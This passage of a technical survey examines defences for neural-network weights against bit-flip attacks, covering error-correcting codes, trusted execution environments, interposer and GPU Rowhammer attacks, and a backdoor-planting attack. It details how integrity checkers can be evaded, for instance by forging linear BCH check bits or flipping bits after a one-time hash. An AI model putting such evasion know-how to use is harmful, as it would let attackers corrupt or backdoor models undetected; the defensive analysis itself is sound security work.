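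SANAI encodes the protected bits with *BCH codes*, which can correct several errors per codeword. The codewords are shortened from a standard length of 127 bits. Rahaman and colleagues use a strong code for language models and random errors, and a light code for most attacks on image classifiers.

| | Strong code | Light code |
|---|---|---|
| Data bits per codeword | 48 | 96 |
| Errors it can correct | 12 | 4 |
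| Check bits stored | 88 | 32 |
| Weights per codeword, four bit planes | 12 | 24 |

SANAI's strong code has 88 check bits, which is more than expected. It is a shortened (127,50) code, which should have 127 − 50 = 77 check bits, and 48 data bits plus 88 check bits would exceed the maximum length of 127. Rahaman and colleagues do not explain the difference, but software rounding is a likely cause. Djelic, in *Linux kernel mirror (for testing)*, documents a BCH library that reserves seven check bits per correctable error in a code of this length, even if the code needs fewer. The Linux kernel code then rounds the total up to whole bytes. Twelve errors give 84 bits, which round up to 88, and four errors give 28, which round up to 32. Both match SANAI's figures. If this explanation is right, 11 of the 88 bits are padding that a more compact version could leave out.

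SANAI uses a secret key to write the check bits into the low-order bits of the carrier weights. In the simplest version, the encoder uses the key to generate a random-looking bit *z* for each carrier weight and stores *b* ⊕ *z* in the weight's lowest bit, where *b* is the check bit and ⊕ is exclusive-or. The stored bits look random without the key, which the decoder uses to generate the same *z* and recover *b*.

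The general version, *spread-transform dither modulation*, comes from digital watermarking. The key generates a list of plus and minus signs *v* and an offset *d* for a group of carrier weights *w*, and the encoder computes *w* · *v* + *d*. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the result lands on one of two interleaved grids, one for 0 and the other for 1. In most tests, each group is a single weight that holds five check bits.

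SANAI also uses the key to shuffle the protected weights. It numbers the protected weights of each layer in a secret random order and fills the codewords in that order. If neighbouring weights shared a codeword, an attacker could overload it by concentrating flips in one place. With the light code, five flips are enough to break a codeword if the attacker knows which weights it contains. Without that knowledge, 400 flips spread at random over 1,000 codewords have about a 6% chance of breaking at least one.

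The strong code also protects the sign bits without relying on secrecy. With four bit planes, each codeword contains 12 weights and so only 12 sign bits, and the code can correct 12 errors. If an attacker flipped every sign bit in the protected layers, the decoder would still repair them all, provided the check bits were intact. To break a codeword, the attacker must flip a second bit in at least one weight.

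To repair the model, the decoder reads the check bits from the carriers using the key, corrects the top bit planes of the protected weights, and leaves their lower bits unchanged. Rahaman and colleagues do not report how long the repair takes in software.

### The chance that a codeword fails

Suppose each of *n* exposed bits flips independently with probability *p*, and the code can correct *t* errors. The codeword fails if more than *t* bits flip, which has the probability

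*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*), summed from *i* = *t* + 1 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. In the main tests, the carriers stay free of errors, so only the 48 data bits of the strong code are exposed. If the carriers are exposed too, the codeword has 48 + 77 = 125 bits that can flip.

| Bit-error rate | Failure, 48 bits exposed | Failure, 125 bits exposed |
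|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 9,400 |
| 6% | 3 in a million | 1 in 27 |
| 12% | 1 in 290 | 3 in 4 |
| 20% | 1 in 7 | nearly all |

Rahaman and colleagues give the same values for 48 exposed bits at 6% and 20%, but their figure for 3% is 1.3 in 10,000. That cannot be right, because codewords would then fail more often when there are fewer errors. The formula gives about 1.2 in 10,000 for the full 127-bit code, so they may have used the wrong codeword length.

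With clean carriers, most of the tested image classifiers lost less than two percentage points of accuracy at a 12% error rate. The exceptions included ViT-B/16, which fell from 85.6% to 77.9%, and a ResNet-18 quantised with LSQ, which fell from 95.0% to 27.4%. Protecting twice as many of the ResNet-18's weights raised its accuracy to 85.8%.

In the test that also corrupted the carriers, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still scored 89.3% at a 12% error rate with the keyed shuffle, compared with 78.8% when the encoder stored the check bits in sequence. This is surprising because the formula predicts that three-quarters of the codewords would fail, and the shuffle shouldn't help against independent random flips, which are already scattered. The result at a 6% error rate, about 94% accuracy with or without the shuffle, is easier to believe.

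Results for the light code are also inconsistent. At a 6% error rate, a codeword with 96 exposed bits contains 5.8 errors on average, more than the four it can correct, so about 69% of codewords should fail. One test of ResNet-50 on ImageNet is consistent with this, as accuracy fell to 2.6%. In another test at the same error rate, the code kept accuracy at 79.9%, while the unrepaired network scored 0%. The second test protected fewer weights and an additional bit plane, but neither change would lower the failure rate. SANAI's results at high random error rates therefore need independent confirmation. The attack tests involve far fewer flips, so these doubts affect them less.

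### How much of a model the code can cover

The check bits have to fit into the layers that the code leaves unprotected. Let *ρ* be the coverage and *W* the number of weights. The protected layers have *ρW* weights with *K* protected bits each. If the code stores *c* check bits for every *k* data bits, it needs room for *ρWKc*/*k* check bits. The carriers offer (1 − *ρ*)*WB* places, where *B* is the number of check bits per carrier weight. The two are equal at the highest possible coverage:

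*ρ*\* = *Bk* / (*Bk* + *Kc*)

For the strong code, *k* = 48 and *c* = 88. With *B* = 5, the ceiling is 48% (240/504) for three bit planes and 41% (240/592) for four. Rahaman and colleagues quote only the higher figure, even though their main language-model tests use four planes. Without the apparent padding, the ceilings would rise to 51% and 44%.

The ceiling depends heavily on *B*. An 8-bit weight that holds five check bits has only three bits left for its own value. This seems to be a large loss, because at least 95% of the weights in every network that Guan and colleagues examined were smaller than 32 in magnitude, which means that their values, apart from the sign, lay entirely in the five lowest bits. The proportion of such small weights may be lower in SANAI's networks because their scale factors are different.

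| Check bits per carrier weight | Strong code, three planes | Strong code, four planes | Light code, four planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 27% | 21% | 60% |
| 5 | 48% | 41% | 79% |

Rahaman and colleagues report that encoding didn't change the accuracy of any CIFAR network. This is plausible for the light code at 10% coverage, which needs only about one check bit for every seven carrier weights. A similar result is harder to believe for language models at 40% coverage, where the check bits would fill almost all the room in the carriers. The repaired Qwen2-0.5B has a perplexity of 17.65 at 10%, 40% and 60% coverage, even though the encoder would write four times as many check bits at 40% as at 10%, so these tests may not have stored the check bits in the weights. Anyone trying the scheme should first measure the encoded model's accuracy without any faults.

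A smaller test on a standard model file gives more direct evidence. Rahaman and colleagues protected the top two bit planes of one matrix in DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights. They wrote 884,736 check bits into the table that converts tokens into numbers, which raised perplexity by only 0.04. Fifty chosen sign flips then raised perplexity from 76.4 to 3,080, and the decoder reversed all fifty.

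Above the ceiling, SANAI stores the remaining check bits in the low-order bits of the protected layers, where the same faults can damage them. This seems to have hurt some language models under random errors. In a test that stored some check bits this way, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.9% to 51.9% at a 6% error rate. Its perplexity, measured separately with no errors where the check bits were stored, stayed at 7.72.

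Models with 4-bit weights don't have enough room for the check bits. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the check bits need about 13% of the model's bits at INT8, where about 62% are available. At INT4, the check bits need about 70% because more layers are sensitive, but only about 18% are available. INT6 works for CIFAR-10 networks but not for ImageNet ones.

### Attacks on image classifiers

To test the shuffle, Rahaman and colleagues ran progressive bit search for 500 flips on six network-dataset pairs. They then applied the same flips to two protected versions of each network, one with neighbouring weights in the same codeword and one with the keyed shuffle. Both versions used the light code and covered 10% of the weights.

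| Network and dataset | Accuracy, adjacent weights | Accuracy, keyed shuffle | Failed codewords, adjacent | Failed codewords, shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10.1% | 94.9% | 22 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 94.8% | 14 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 75.5% | 26 | 0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.9% | 75.8% | 49 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.0% | 1.5% | 14 | 0 |
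| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.7% | 81.9% | 9 | 5 |

The shuffle adds no check bits, so all of the improvement comes from spreading the same flips over more codewords. With adjacent weights, the worst codeword in each network had 10 to 15 errors. In the five settings where all codewords survived with the shuffle, none had more than three errors.

However, the figures for adjacent weights may exaggerate the benefit of the shuffle. In all four CIFAR settings, they match the accuracy of the unprotected network to two decimal places, although the code should have repaired at least some of the flips. One set of figures may have been copied from the other. A separate test with 100 flips in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still shows a clear benefit, with 66.0% accuracy for adjacent weights and 95.1% with the shuffle.

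ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 1.5% because of damage to the unprotected 90% of its weights. The shuffle helped more against smaller attacks. After 100 flips, accuracy was 46.0% with adjacent weights and 75.4% with the shuffle. After 250 flips, it was 0% with adjacent weights and 50.6% with the shuffle.

Compact networks fared worse, even with the strong code. After 500 flips on CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 64.1% for the protected MobileNet-V2 and 10.3% for EfficientNet-B0, although at most one codeword failed in either network. Most of the damage was probably in unprotected weights.

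The search that found all these flips ran on the undefended network, so it did not exclude the protected layers. An attacker who knew which weights were protected would search the other 90%. These results therefore show how well the code repairs flips, but not how well protecting 10% of the weights defends a network.

### Attacks on language models

Rahaman and colleagues tested language models against two attacks, AttentionBreaker, which makes a model produce nonsense, and SilentStriker, which makes its answers wrong but keeps them fluent. They used the strong code with four bit planes. Coverage was 40% in the AttentionBreaker tests below and 60% in the SilentStriker tests. The table gives accuracy on MMLU questions.

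| Attack | Model | Flips | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | Qwen2-0.5B | 26 | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| AttentionBreaker | Qwen2.5-7B | 500 | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| AttentionBreaker | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,018,082 | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| SilentStriker | Qwen2-0.5B | 160 | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| SilentStriker | Llama 3.2 1B | 160 | 22.0% | 31.0% |
| SilentStriker | Qwen2.5-7B | 160 | 76.0% | 78.5% |
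| SilentStriker | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 160 | 37.0% | 70.0% |

In every case, the decoder restored the original weights exactly. For AttentionBreaker, this follows from the design, because the attack flips only sign bits, all the bits it chose were in protected layers, and the strong code can repair any number of sign flips there. The code does not protect any matrix that the ranking leaves out.

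Rahaman and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that chose which bits to flip based on how much damage would remain after repair. It flipped 1,174,405 bits in Llama 3 8B Instruct without lasting effect. But it, too, flipped only sign bits in protected layers, where no choice of flips could succeed. A more realistic adaptive attacker would look for vulnerable weights in the 60% of the model that the code doesn't cover, or flip lower bits as well.

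The attacks may also have been weaker than the originals, because Rahaman and colleagues re-implemented them for their own INT8 models. AttentionBreaker's search is meant to find a small set of flips, but on Llama 3 8B Instruct it selected more than a million, which raised perplexity to 504. Flipping just the ten highest-ranked sign bits raised perplexity to 64,978. The search is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do elsewhere in the model, though the guarantee for sign bits is unaffected.

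The tests excluded the table that converts tokens into numbers and the matrix that produces the output. SANAI's code covers only integer weights, so a quantised model's remaining floating-point numbers also need separate protection.

### Attackers who know the code

An attacker who knows which weights share a codeword can put 13 errors into that codeword, one more than the strong code can correct. Rahaman and colleagues tested this attack on Qwen2-0.5B with 40% coverage. The table gives the perplexity after repair. Without an attack, the perplexity is 17.65.

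| Errors | Adjacent weights, known layout | Keyed shuffle, secret key | Keyed shuffle, known key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 18.1 | 17.65 | 18.4 |
| 65 | 28.0 | 17.65 | 34.9 |
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

AttentionBreaker raised the undefended model's perplexity to 11,935 with 26 flips. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that doing the same damage when the layout is known and unshuffled takes about 600 errors, 23 times as many. With Rowhammer, the difficulty would increase by more than the error count does, because the attacker needs 13 weak cells at exact positions among the 48 bits of one codeword, and the same in dozens of others.

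While the key stayed secret, the attack had no effect at any budget tested, because no codeword received more than three errors. An attacker with the key could break codewords again. Rahaman and colleagues say that each error then does less damage than with the unshuffled layout, but this holds only for 260 and 650 errors. With 1,300 errors, the damage was greater. On Llama 3.2 1B, the attacker with the key did more damage at every budget for which both figures are available. The shuffle therefore seems to give no reliable benefit once the key leaks.

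Rahaman and colleagues also present the key as access control, because a thief who copies the model cannot repair it without the key. With the wrong key and a 3% error rate, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 44.6% instead of 94.7%. But an undamaged copy works without decoding, so the key does not stop a thief from using one.

Another claim is that the check bits survive fine-tuning. Every check bit was still readable after ten rounds of further training at two ordinary learning rates, although this was a mild test because the networks were trained on the same dataset as before. Even if the check bits are readable, they may no longer match the model. If fine-tuning changes one of the top bits of a protected weight, the decoder treats the change as an error and may undo it, so an operator should re-encode the model after fine-tuning.

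For specialised chips, Rahaman and colleagues designed a hardware checker that reads the weights on their way from memory to the processor. It uses a separate, smaller BCH code over blocks of 16 weights, with the check bits in the lowest bit of 14 of them. In tests on a small classifier with 140,384 weights, it detected every single flip, added 0.41% to the chip's area and caused no delay. The checker only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software. A version that corrected errors itself silently made wrong repairs in 44% to 47% of blocks that held more errors than the code could correct.

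They say that an attacker cannot forge this checker's bits without the secret on the chip, even after writing to the weights through compromised software. This seems too strong. BCH codes are linear, so the exclusive-or of two valid codewords is also a valid codeword. An attacker can therefore choose a valid codeword and flip exactly the positions where it has a 1. The secret bits cancel out, and the checker detects no error. This takes at least five flips at exact positions in a block, which is hard with Rowhammer but easy with ordinary writes. A message authentication code would detect the change.

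The keyed shuffle in the software version makes this kind of forgery much harder, because the attacker doesn't know which weights and check bits belong together. But the decoder needs the key every time it repairs the model. If the key is stored in ordinary memory, an attacker who can read that memory can use it to work out the layout and target individual codewords.

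## What a trusted execution environment guarantees about memory

A trusted execution environment can keep a software checker, its reference hash and its keys out of an attacker's reach. However, vendors use the term both for products that detect a physical bit flip and for products that let the program continue with corrupted data.

### Four separate properties

*Isolation* keeps other software out. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program, called an enclave. The processor ignores other software's writes to the enclave and returns only 1s when that software tries to read it, as Jang, Lee and colleagues explained in 2017 in *SGX-Bomb*.

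*Encryption* hides data from anyone who reads the memory chips directly. The processor encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back. Isolation does not depend on encryption, since all SGX enclaves on a machine share one encryption key and separate access checks keep them apart (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*).

*Integrity protection* detects data that has changed in memory without a legitimate write. It is the property that matters most against bit flips and the one products most often lack.

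*Attestation* lets someone elsewhere verify what software started in the enclave and that the hardware is genuine. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes how this works in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine. As each piece of software loads, the system computes its hash *h* and updates a register *R*:

*R* ← SHA-384(*R* ‖ *h*)

The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Software cannot set the register to a chosen value, so the final value depends on everything that loaded and the order in which it loaded. A remote user sends a random number and receives a signed report containing that number and the registers. The user checks that the signature traces back to Intel and that the registers hold the expected values. A model's owner can withhold the key that decrypts the weights until this check succeeds.

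An operator could add a hash of the weights to these measurements, which would show that the right model was loaded. But the recorded hash does not change if a bit in the weights flips later, so attestation cannot replace checking the weights while the model is in service.

### Why encryption alone does not stop tampering

Server processors mostly encrypt memory with AES-XTS, which works on 16-byte blocks. If one bit of an encrypted block flips, decryption still produces 16 bytes, but they are effectively random. Decryption doesn't detect the change, so a model will use the garbled bytes as weights.

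A 16-byte block holds eight FP16 weights. The top exponent bit of each weight is normally 0, but in a garbled block it has a 50% chance of being 1. The chance that at least one of the eight weights becomes 2 or larger in magnitude is 1 − (1/2)^8, or 99.6%. The chance that at least one becomes infinity or not-a-number is 22%.

Encryption without an integrity check can therefore make it easier to wreck an unquantised model. GPUHammer worked only when a weak cell lined up with a top exponent bit. If the same memory had been encrypted this way, flipping any bit in a 128-bit block would probably have produced a very large weight. INT8 limits the damage to each weight, but a garbled block replaces 16 weights at once, and about half of the new values would fall outside −64 to 63, the range that contains nearly all weights in ordinary image classifiers.

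Encryption helps against attackers who want a specific change. Without the key, they cannot predict what a flip will produce, so they cannot compute which bits to flip to plant a backdoor or one false answer. *Obelix* (2025) makes the same point about AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which relies on encryption to prevent targeted changes. An attacker cannot insert chosen data but can still corrupt existing data, which is enough to break some cryptographic software.

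The effect of tampering also depends on the type of encryption. *SecScale* (2024) reports that client versions of SGX, for ordinary PCs, use AES in counter mode. This mode combines the data with a random-looking string by exclusive-or, so flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit of the decrypted weight. With counter mode alone, an attacker could choose exactly which bits of a weight to flip, so client SGX also needs an integrity check.

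### How the processor checks integrity

The simplest check uses a keyed tag, or message authentication code. When the processor writes a block of memory, it computes a tag from the encrypted data and a secret key and stores the tag next to the data. On every read, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who changes the data cannot compute a matching tag without the key.

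TDX can store a 28-bit tag for each 64-byte block. *TME-Box* (2024) reports that the hardware computes the tag with SHA-3, a standard hash function. A random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. An attacker making one attempt a minute, with the virtual machine restarting after each failure, would need about 500 years on average to succeed. Intel (2026) gives the length as 29 bits, which probably includes a bit that marks the block's owner.

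The tags go into the spare bits that server memory provides for error correction, so they use no ordinary memory but leave fewer bits for repairs. A module with eight spare bits for every 64 data bits has 64 spare bits per block, and the tag and owner bit would take 29 of them.

Tags alone do not prevent *replay*, in which an attacker copies an encrypted block and its tag and later puts both back. The old tag is still correct for the old data. To prevent this, client SGX gives each block a counter that increases with every write, and uses the counter in the encryption. The attacker must then restore the old counter as well, so the counters also need protection. The processor groups them into nodes of a tree, and each node has its own counter one level up. The root stays on the processor chip, where an attacker cannot restore an old value.

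Johnson and colleagues report that each additional level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight. An idealised tree of this kind would need seven levels to protect 128 MiB, which is 8^7 blocks of 64 bytes, and nine levels to protect 8 GiB. If each node is the same size as a data block, the tree needs extra memory equal to 1/8 + 1/64 + …, or about one-seventh, of the memory it protects.

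| Protection for an 8 GB model | Storage | Main effect on speed | Detects a flip | Detects replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption only | none | a small delay per memory access | no | no |
| 28-bit tag per 64 bytes | 440 MB, in the ECC bits | computing a tag per memory access | yes | no |
| Tags and counter tree | about 1.1 GB for the tree, plus the tags | additional reads to check the tree | yes | yes |

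The tree slows memory access mainly because reading it uses memory bandwidth. For a single read, the processor may have to fetch a node from every level, except those already in its cache. A language model mostly reads its weights in order, so neighbouring blocks could reuse the same fetched nodes, and the tree might increase memory traffic by about the same proportion as it increases storage. Programs that jump around in memory would slow down more.

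Replay is a smaller danger for weights than for data that changes often. Weights stay the same while a model is in service, so an attacker could only restore what the memory held before they were loaded, such as zeros or an earlier version of the model. To replay an old block with Rowhammer, an attacker would have to flip about half of its 512 bits at exact positions. A tag alone is therefore enough against Rowhammer, and the tree matters mainly against an attacker who can record and replace data on the memory bus.

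Unlike most software checks, hardware tags cover the whole enclave and are checked on every read. This removes the gap between scheduled checks and the need to rank weights to decide which ones to protect.

### What each platform does about a flip

Client SGX has encryption, tags and the counter tree. It detects a flip on the next read and stops the whole machine. However, its protected memory is small. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB for client hardware and 1 TB for servers. Even if all 512 MB were available for weights, it would hold only about 6% of an 8 GB model.

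Server SGX supports far more memory because Intel removed the tree. Johnson and colleagues explain that the tree took up too much memory and slowed programs down, while encryption alone adds only a small delay. In place of the tree, the processor uses one spare bit per block to record whether an enclave last wrote it. If an enclave reads a block that other software has overwritten, the processor disables SGX. Rowhammer doesn't write to the block, so this bit normally stays the same and the processor doesn't detect the change. According to Johnson and colleagues, the new design preserves integrity against software attacks but not against hardware attacks. Rowhammer falls between these categories because it uses software to cause a physical change.

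TDX has two integrity modes. *Logical integrity* uses only an owner bit, much like server SGX, while *cryptographic integrity* adds the 28-bit tag. *Intel TDX Demystified* states that only the cryptographic mode detects Rowhammer flips. A provider can therefore truthfully advertise TDX on a machine that doesn't detect these flips, so a customer should ask which mode is on. Intel lists the cryptographic mode for fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores.

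AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, prevents the host's software from writing to a protected virtual machine. *Obelix* says that AMD uses only encryption to protect against physical changes, and Chuang and colleagues say that server enclaves in general lack the integrity guarantees that the older PC versions had. A bit flip in SEV-SNP memory would therefore probably produce a garbled block, though neither source tested this.

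NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs are the least clear case. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists as unknown whether its Rowhammer attack would work in this mode. NVIDIA does not appear to have said publicly whether these GPUs check the integrity of their own memory beyond ordinary ECC. The CPU's tags cover only the CPU's memory, so they would not detect flips in GPU memory. Until NVIDIA documents such a check, an operator should assume that these flips can go undetected and keep both ECC and software checks on.

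| Platform | Response to a flip that ECC has not repaired | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | detects it and halts the whole machine | laboratory test |
| Server SGX without tags | misses it; 16 bytes decrypt to garbage | inferred from Intel's design |
| TDX, logical integrity | misses it; 16 bytes decrypt to garbage | published analysis and the type of encryption |
| TDX, cryptographic integrity | detects it and stops the virtual machine, sometimes the host | published descriptions |
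| AMD SEV-SNP | probably misses it; 16 bytes decrypt to garbage | inferred from descriptions of SEV |
| NVIDIA confidential-computing GPU | unknown | no public description found |

Server memory normally also has ECC, which acts before the enclave's protection. Johnson and colleagues designed server SGX to check the owner bit only after ECC has run, so that an ordinary memory fault would not disable SGX. On the platforms that don't detect flips, the remaining danger comes from three or more flips in one codeword, as it does on a graphics card with ECC.

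### When a detected flip stops the machine

Intel designed client SGX on the assumption that only someone with physical access could corrupt enclave memory, and stopping the machine was a reasonable response to such an attack. Jang and colleagues showed that software without special privileges could trigger the same response. Their program ran in its own enclave and used Rowhammer to flip bits in its own memory. When it read the damaged data, the processor locked the memory controller and the computer froze until someone switched it off and on again.

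The fastest successful attack took 283 seconds on a desktop processor with DDR4 memory and default settings. Jang and colleagues also made the machine refresh its memory less often to imitate more vulnerable memory. The shortest time fell to 30 seconds when they doubled the refresh interval and to one second when they increased it about eightfold.

This attack mainly concerns cloud providers that let customers run their own enclaves on shared machines. The operating system cannot look inside an enclave, so it cannot see that the program there is attacking memory. *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses* (2017) warns that attackers could use the same response for a coordinated shutdown of many cloud machines. A company that runs only its own enclaves faces much less risk from this attack.

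TDX is meant to confine the damage to one customer. When a virtual machine reads a block with a wrong tag, the processor marks the block as poisoned, and the TDX software puts that virtual machine into a fatal state from which it cannot resume. But if the TDX software itself reads a poisoned block, TDX stops working on the whole machine. According to a 2021 message in the *KVM* discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, reading a poisoned block can raise an error that the system can handle or shut the machine down. Current Linux kernel documentation, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, describes the error but not the shutdown, and does so for a different fault that also poisons memory.

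For most model servers, an outage is better than answers from a corrupted model. The operator should still plan for outages by running a second copy on another machine and investigating repeated integrity failures. Automatically restarting the model on the same memory would let the attacker stop it again.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that use an *interposer* against server enclaves. An interposer is a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of these attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, to the same weakness. Server processors vary the encryption by memory address but not over time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. Client SGX resisted this type of attack because its encryption changed with every write.

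TEE.fail reads encrypted data on the bus without changing it. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They recorded the encrypted forms of known values and matched them with the data they saw on the bus while the processor was signing an attestation report. This revealed a secret signing key from a fully updated Intel machine, which they could use to sign false reports for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing attestation using a report from a different computer.

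A false report removes the customer's evidence that the weights are in an enclave, although it does not alter the weights. The host could then run a modified model on an ordinary machine.

Battering RAM can change memory directly. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. It behaves normally while the machine starts, so it passes the processor's start-up checks. The attacker then switches it on to redirect protected addresses to memory that the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory". Intel describes the result for SGX as arbitrary read and write access, which would be enough to alter a model's weights precisely.

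Battering RAM works on DDR4 systems with server SGX or SEV-SNP, and TEE.fail works on newer DDR5 systems with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. Intel says its cryptographic integrity mode can add protection against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM, but this mode would not stop TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic. Intel also says its standard memory encryption was never meant to protect integrity against someone with physical access. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation.

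These attacks matter when the enclave is meant to keep out someone who has access to the machine, such as a dishonest hosting company, a data-centre employee, or the owner of a device that contains someone else's model. They matter much less to a company that uses its own guarded servers and worries about remote attackers. *TEE Anchor* makes a similar point about large cloud providers, whose data centres are hard to enter. Customers can ask for evidence that a machine is in such a place. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates used in attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects are starting to verify locations or accept only listed processors.

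Attestation can also fail without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack runs unauthorised code on the chip's security processor, then extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Customers who depend on attestation should therefore check whether their provider uses Milan processors.

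### Why a checker should not trust the operating system

A software checker on an ordinary server depends on the operating system to load it, give it the right data and deliver its alarms. GPUBreach shows how bit flips on a graphics card can undermine all three. Lin and colleagues tested an A6000 with ECC off and assumed an attacker who could run only ordinary GPU programs. The attacker flipped bits in the card's page tables and gained access to all of the card's memory. GPUThor later took over a host even with ECC on.

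The attack on the host went through NVIDIA's driver, which runs with full privileges on the CPU. Even with the IOMMU on, the card can reach the driver's shared buffers. The driver used lengths and positions from these buffers without checking them, so a compromised card could supply false values that made the driver overwrite other parts of the operating system's memory. This gave the attacker full administrator rights. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses such values unchecked. The host attack worked with a wide range of driver versions, and on two other GPUs when the researchers simulated the flips.

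Keeping the checker, its hash and its key in a CPU enclave prevents an attacker who controls the operating system from changing them, but leaves two gaps. First, the enclave usually receives the GPU's weights through the operating system, which could supply a clean copy while the GPU uses a damaged one. Closing this gap requires a protected connection between the enclave and the GPU, or running the sensitive part of the model inside the enclave. Second, the attacker can stop the enclave from running. To counter this, a separate machine could send the enclave a fresh random number to sign together with each result, and block the model's answers if no valid result arrives.

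Keys are unsafe in GPU memory too. Lin and colleagues recovered a private key from NVIDIA's cryptographic library in 44 of 1,000 runs, although each key was in memory for less than a millisecond. A secret key that a decoder keeps on the card for hours would be easier to recover.

GPUBreach also shows that an attacker can destroy a model's accuracy without changing its weights, so a hash of the weights would not detect the attack. Lin and colleagues changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that performs matrix multiplication. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

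They call this change hard to detect because users cannot normally inspect code on the GPU. But a classifier with 0.1% accuracy fails almost any test with known answers. A fixed test input, like the one LM-Fix uses for language models, should reveal the damage if the altered code processes it. An operator should therefore both hash the weights and regularly test the model's output.

### Devices whose CPU and GPU share memory

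Many laptops and small devices have an integrated GPU that reads the weights from memory it shares with the CPU, so a program on the CPU can damage the model without access to the GPU.

*BridgeHammer* uses this to plant a backdoor in image classifiers. The attacker first maps the weak cells in the machine's memory and designs a backdoor to fit them. When the victim loads the model, the attacker pauses it twice, first to get the chosen weights into vulnerable memory and then to flip the bits before the GPU starts work. The tests covered three networks in INT8 and 32-bit floating-point form on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700.

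Inputs with the hidden trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer 88.9% of the time on average. Accuracy on normal inputs averaged 86.3%, about six percentage points below the original models. Regular accuracy tests could reveal this drop, although an operator who had never measured the original model might miss it. The attack used between 70 and 1,701 flips, partly because the attacker had to accept every flip that the weak cells produced.

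The attack also assumes that the attacker can read the model file and pause the victim's process with a standard system signal. On Linux, an ordinary program can send that signal only to processes run by the same user. Running the model under its own account and making the file unreadable to other accounts should therefore block the attack as published, unless the attacker has administrator rights. Both steps are free, so an operator should take them first.

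The SHA-256 check tested as a defence detected these flips, but it runs only once, after the software connects the weights to the GPU and before the first answer. An attacker who can pause the process could pause it again after the check and flip the same bits undetected. The device therefore needs further checks while the model is in use. These are practical for small models, since hashing the 262 KiB of weights in the smallest classifier took 2.4 milliseconds.

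Client SGX, which this generation of Intel processors supports, is not a simple way to protect the weights from this attack. It blocks all access from outside the enclave, including by the integrated GPU, so weights that the GPU reads directly have to stay in ordinary memory. The enclave could hold the reference hash and the checking program, or run a small part of the model on the CPU.

The results come from one Intel desktop, and the researchers leave NVIDIA's Jetson boards and AMD's combined processors to future work. Such devices often sit in robots, cameras or vehicles, where an attacker may be able to open the case. Their operators should therefore treat physical attacks on memory as a realistic threat, even if the same model would be safe from them in a guarded data centre.

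## Dividing a model between an enclave and ordinary memory

An enclave can hold the whole model, only the critical weights, or only what it needs to check weights stored outside. Keeping less inside saves protected memory, but more data then has to cross the enclave boundary while the model runs. These crossings can take longer than the protected calculations.

| Design | Inside the enclave | Crosses the boundary | What a flip outside can do |
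|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | all weights and calculations | prompts and answers | cannot reach the weights |
| Critical weights | the chosen weights and their share of the work | intermediate values at every divided layer | damage any weight left outside |
| Verifier only | hashes, keys, check bits or a clean copy | the weights, or the inputs and outputs of each layer | damage any weight until a check finds it |

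### The whole model inside

When the whole model is inside the enclave, its protection depends on how the platform responds to a bit flip. Responses range from stopping the machine to computing with garbled data.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights running entirely inside CPU enclaves on Intel servers. On a single processor, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5% to 10.7%. Part of the TDX loss comes from running in a virtual machine, which many operators already do.

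Spreading a model over two processors was much slower, because the machine encrypts the traffic between them and the enclave software places data badly. The overhead was 12% to 24% for TDX and up to 230% for SGX. The 70-billion-weight model did not fit in one processor's memory, and it missed the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is roughly reading speed.

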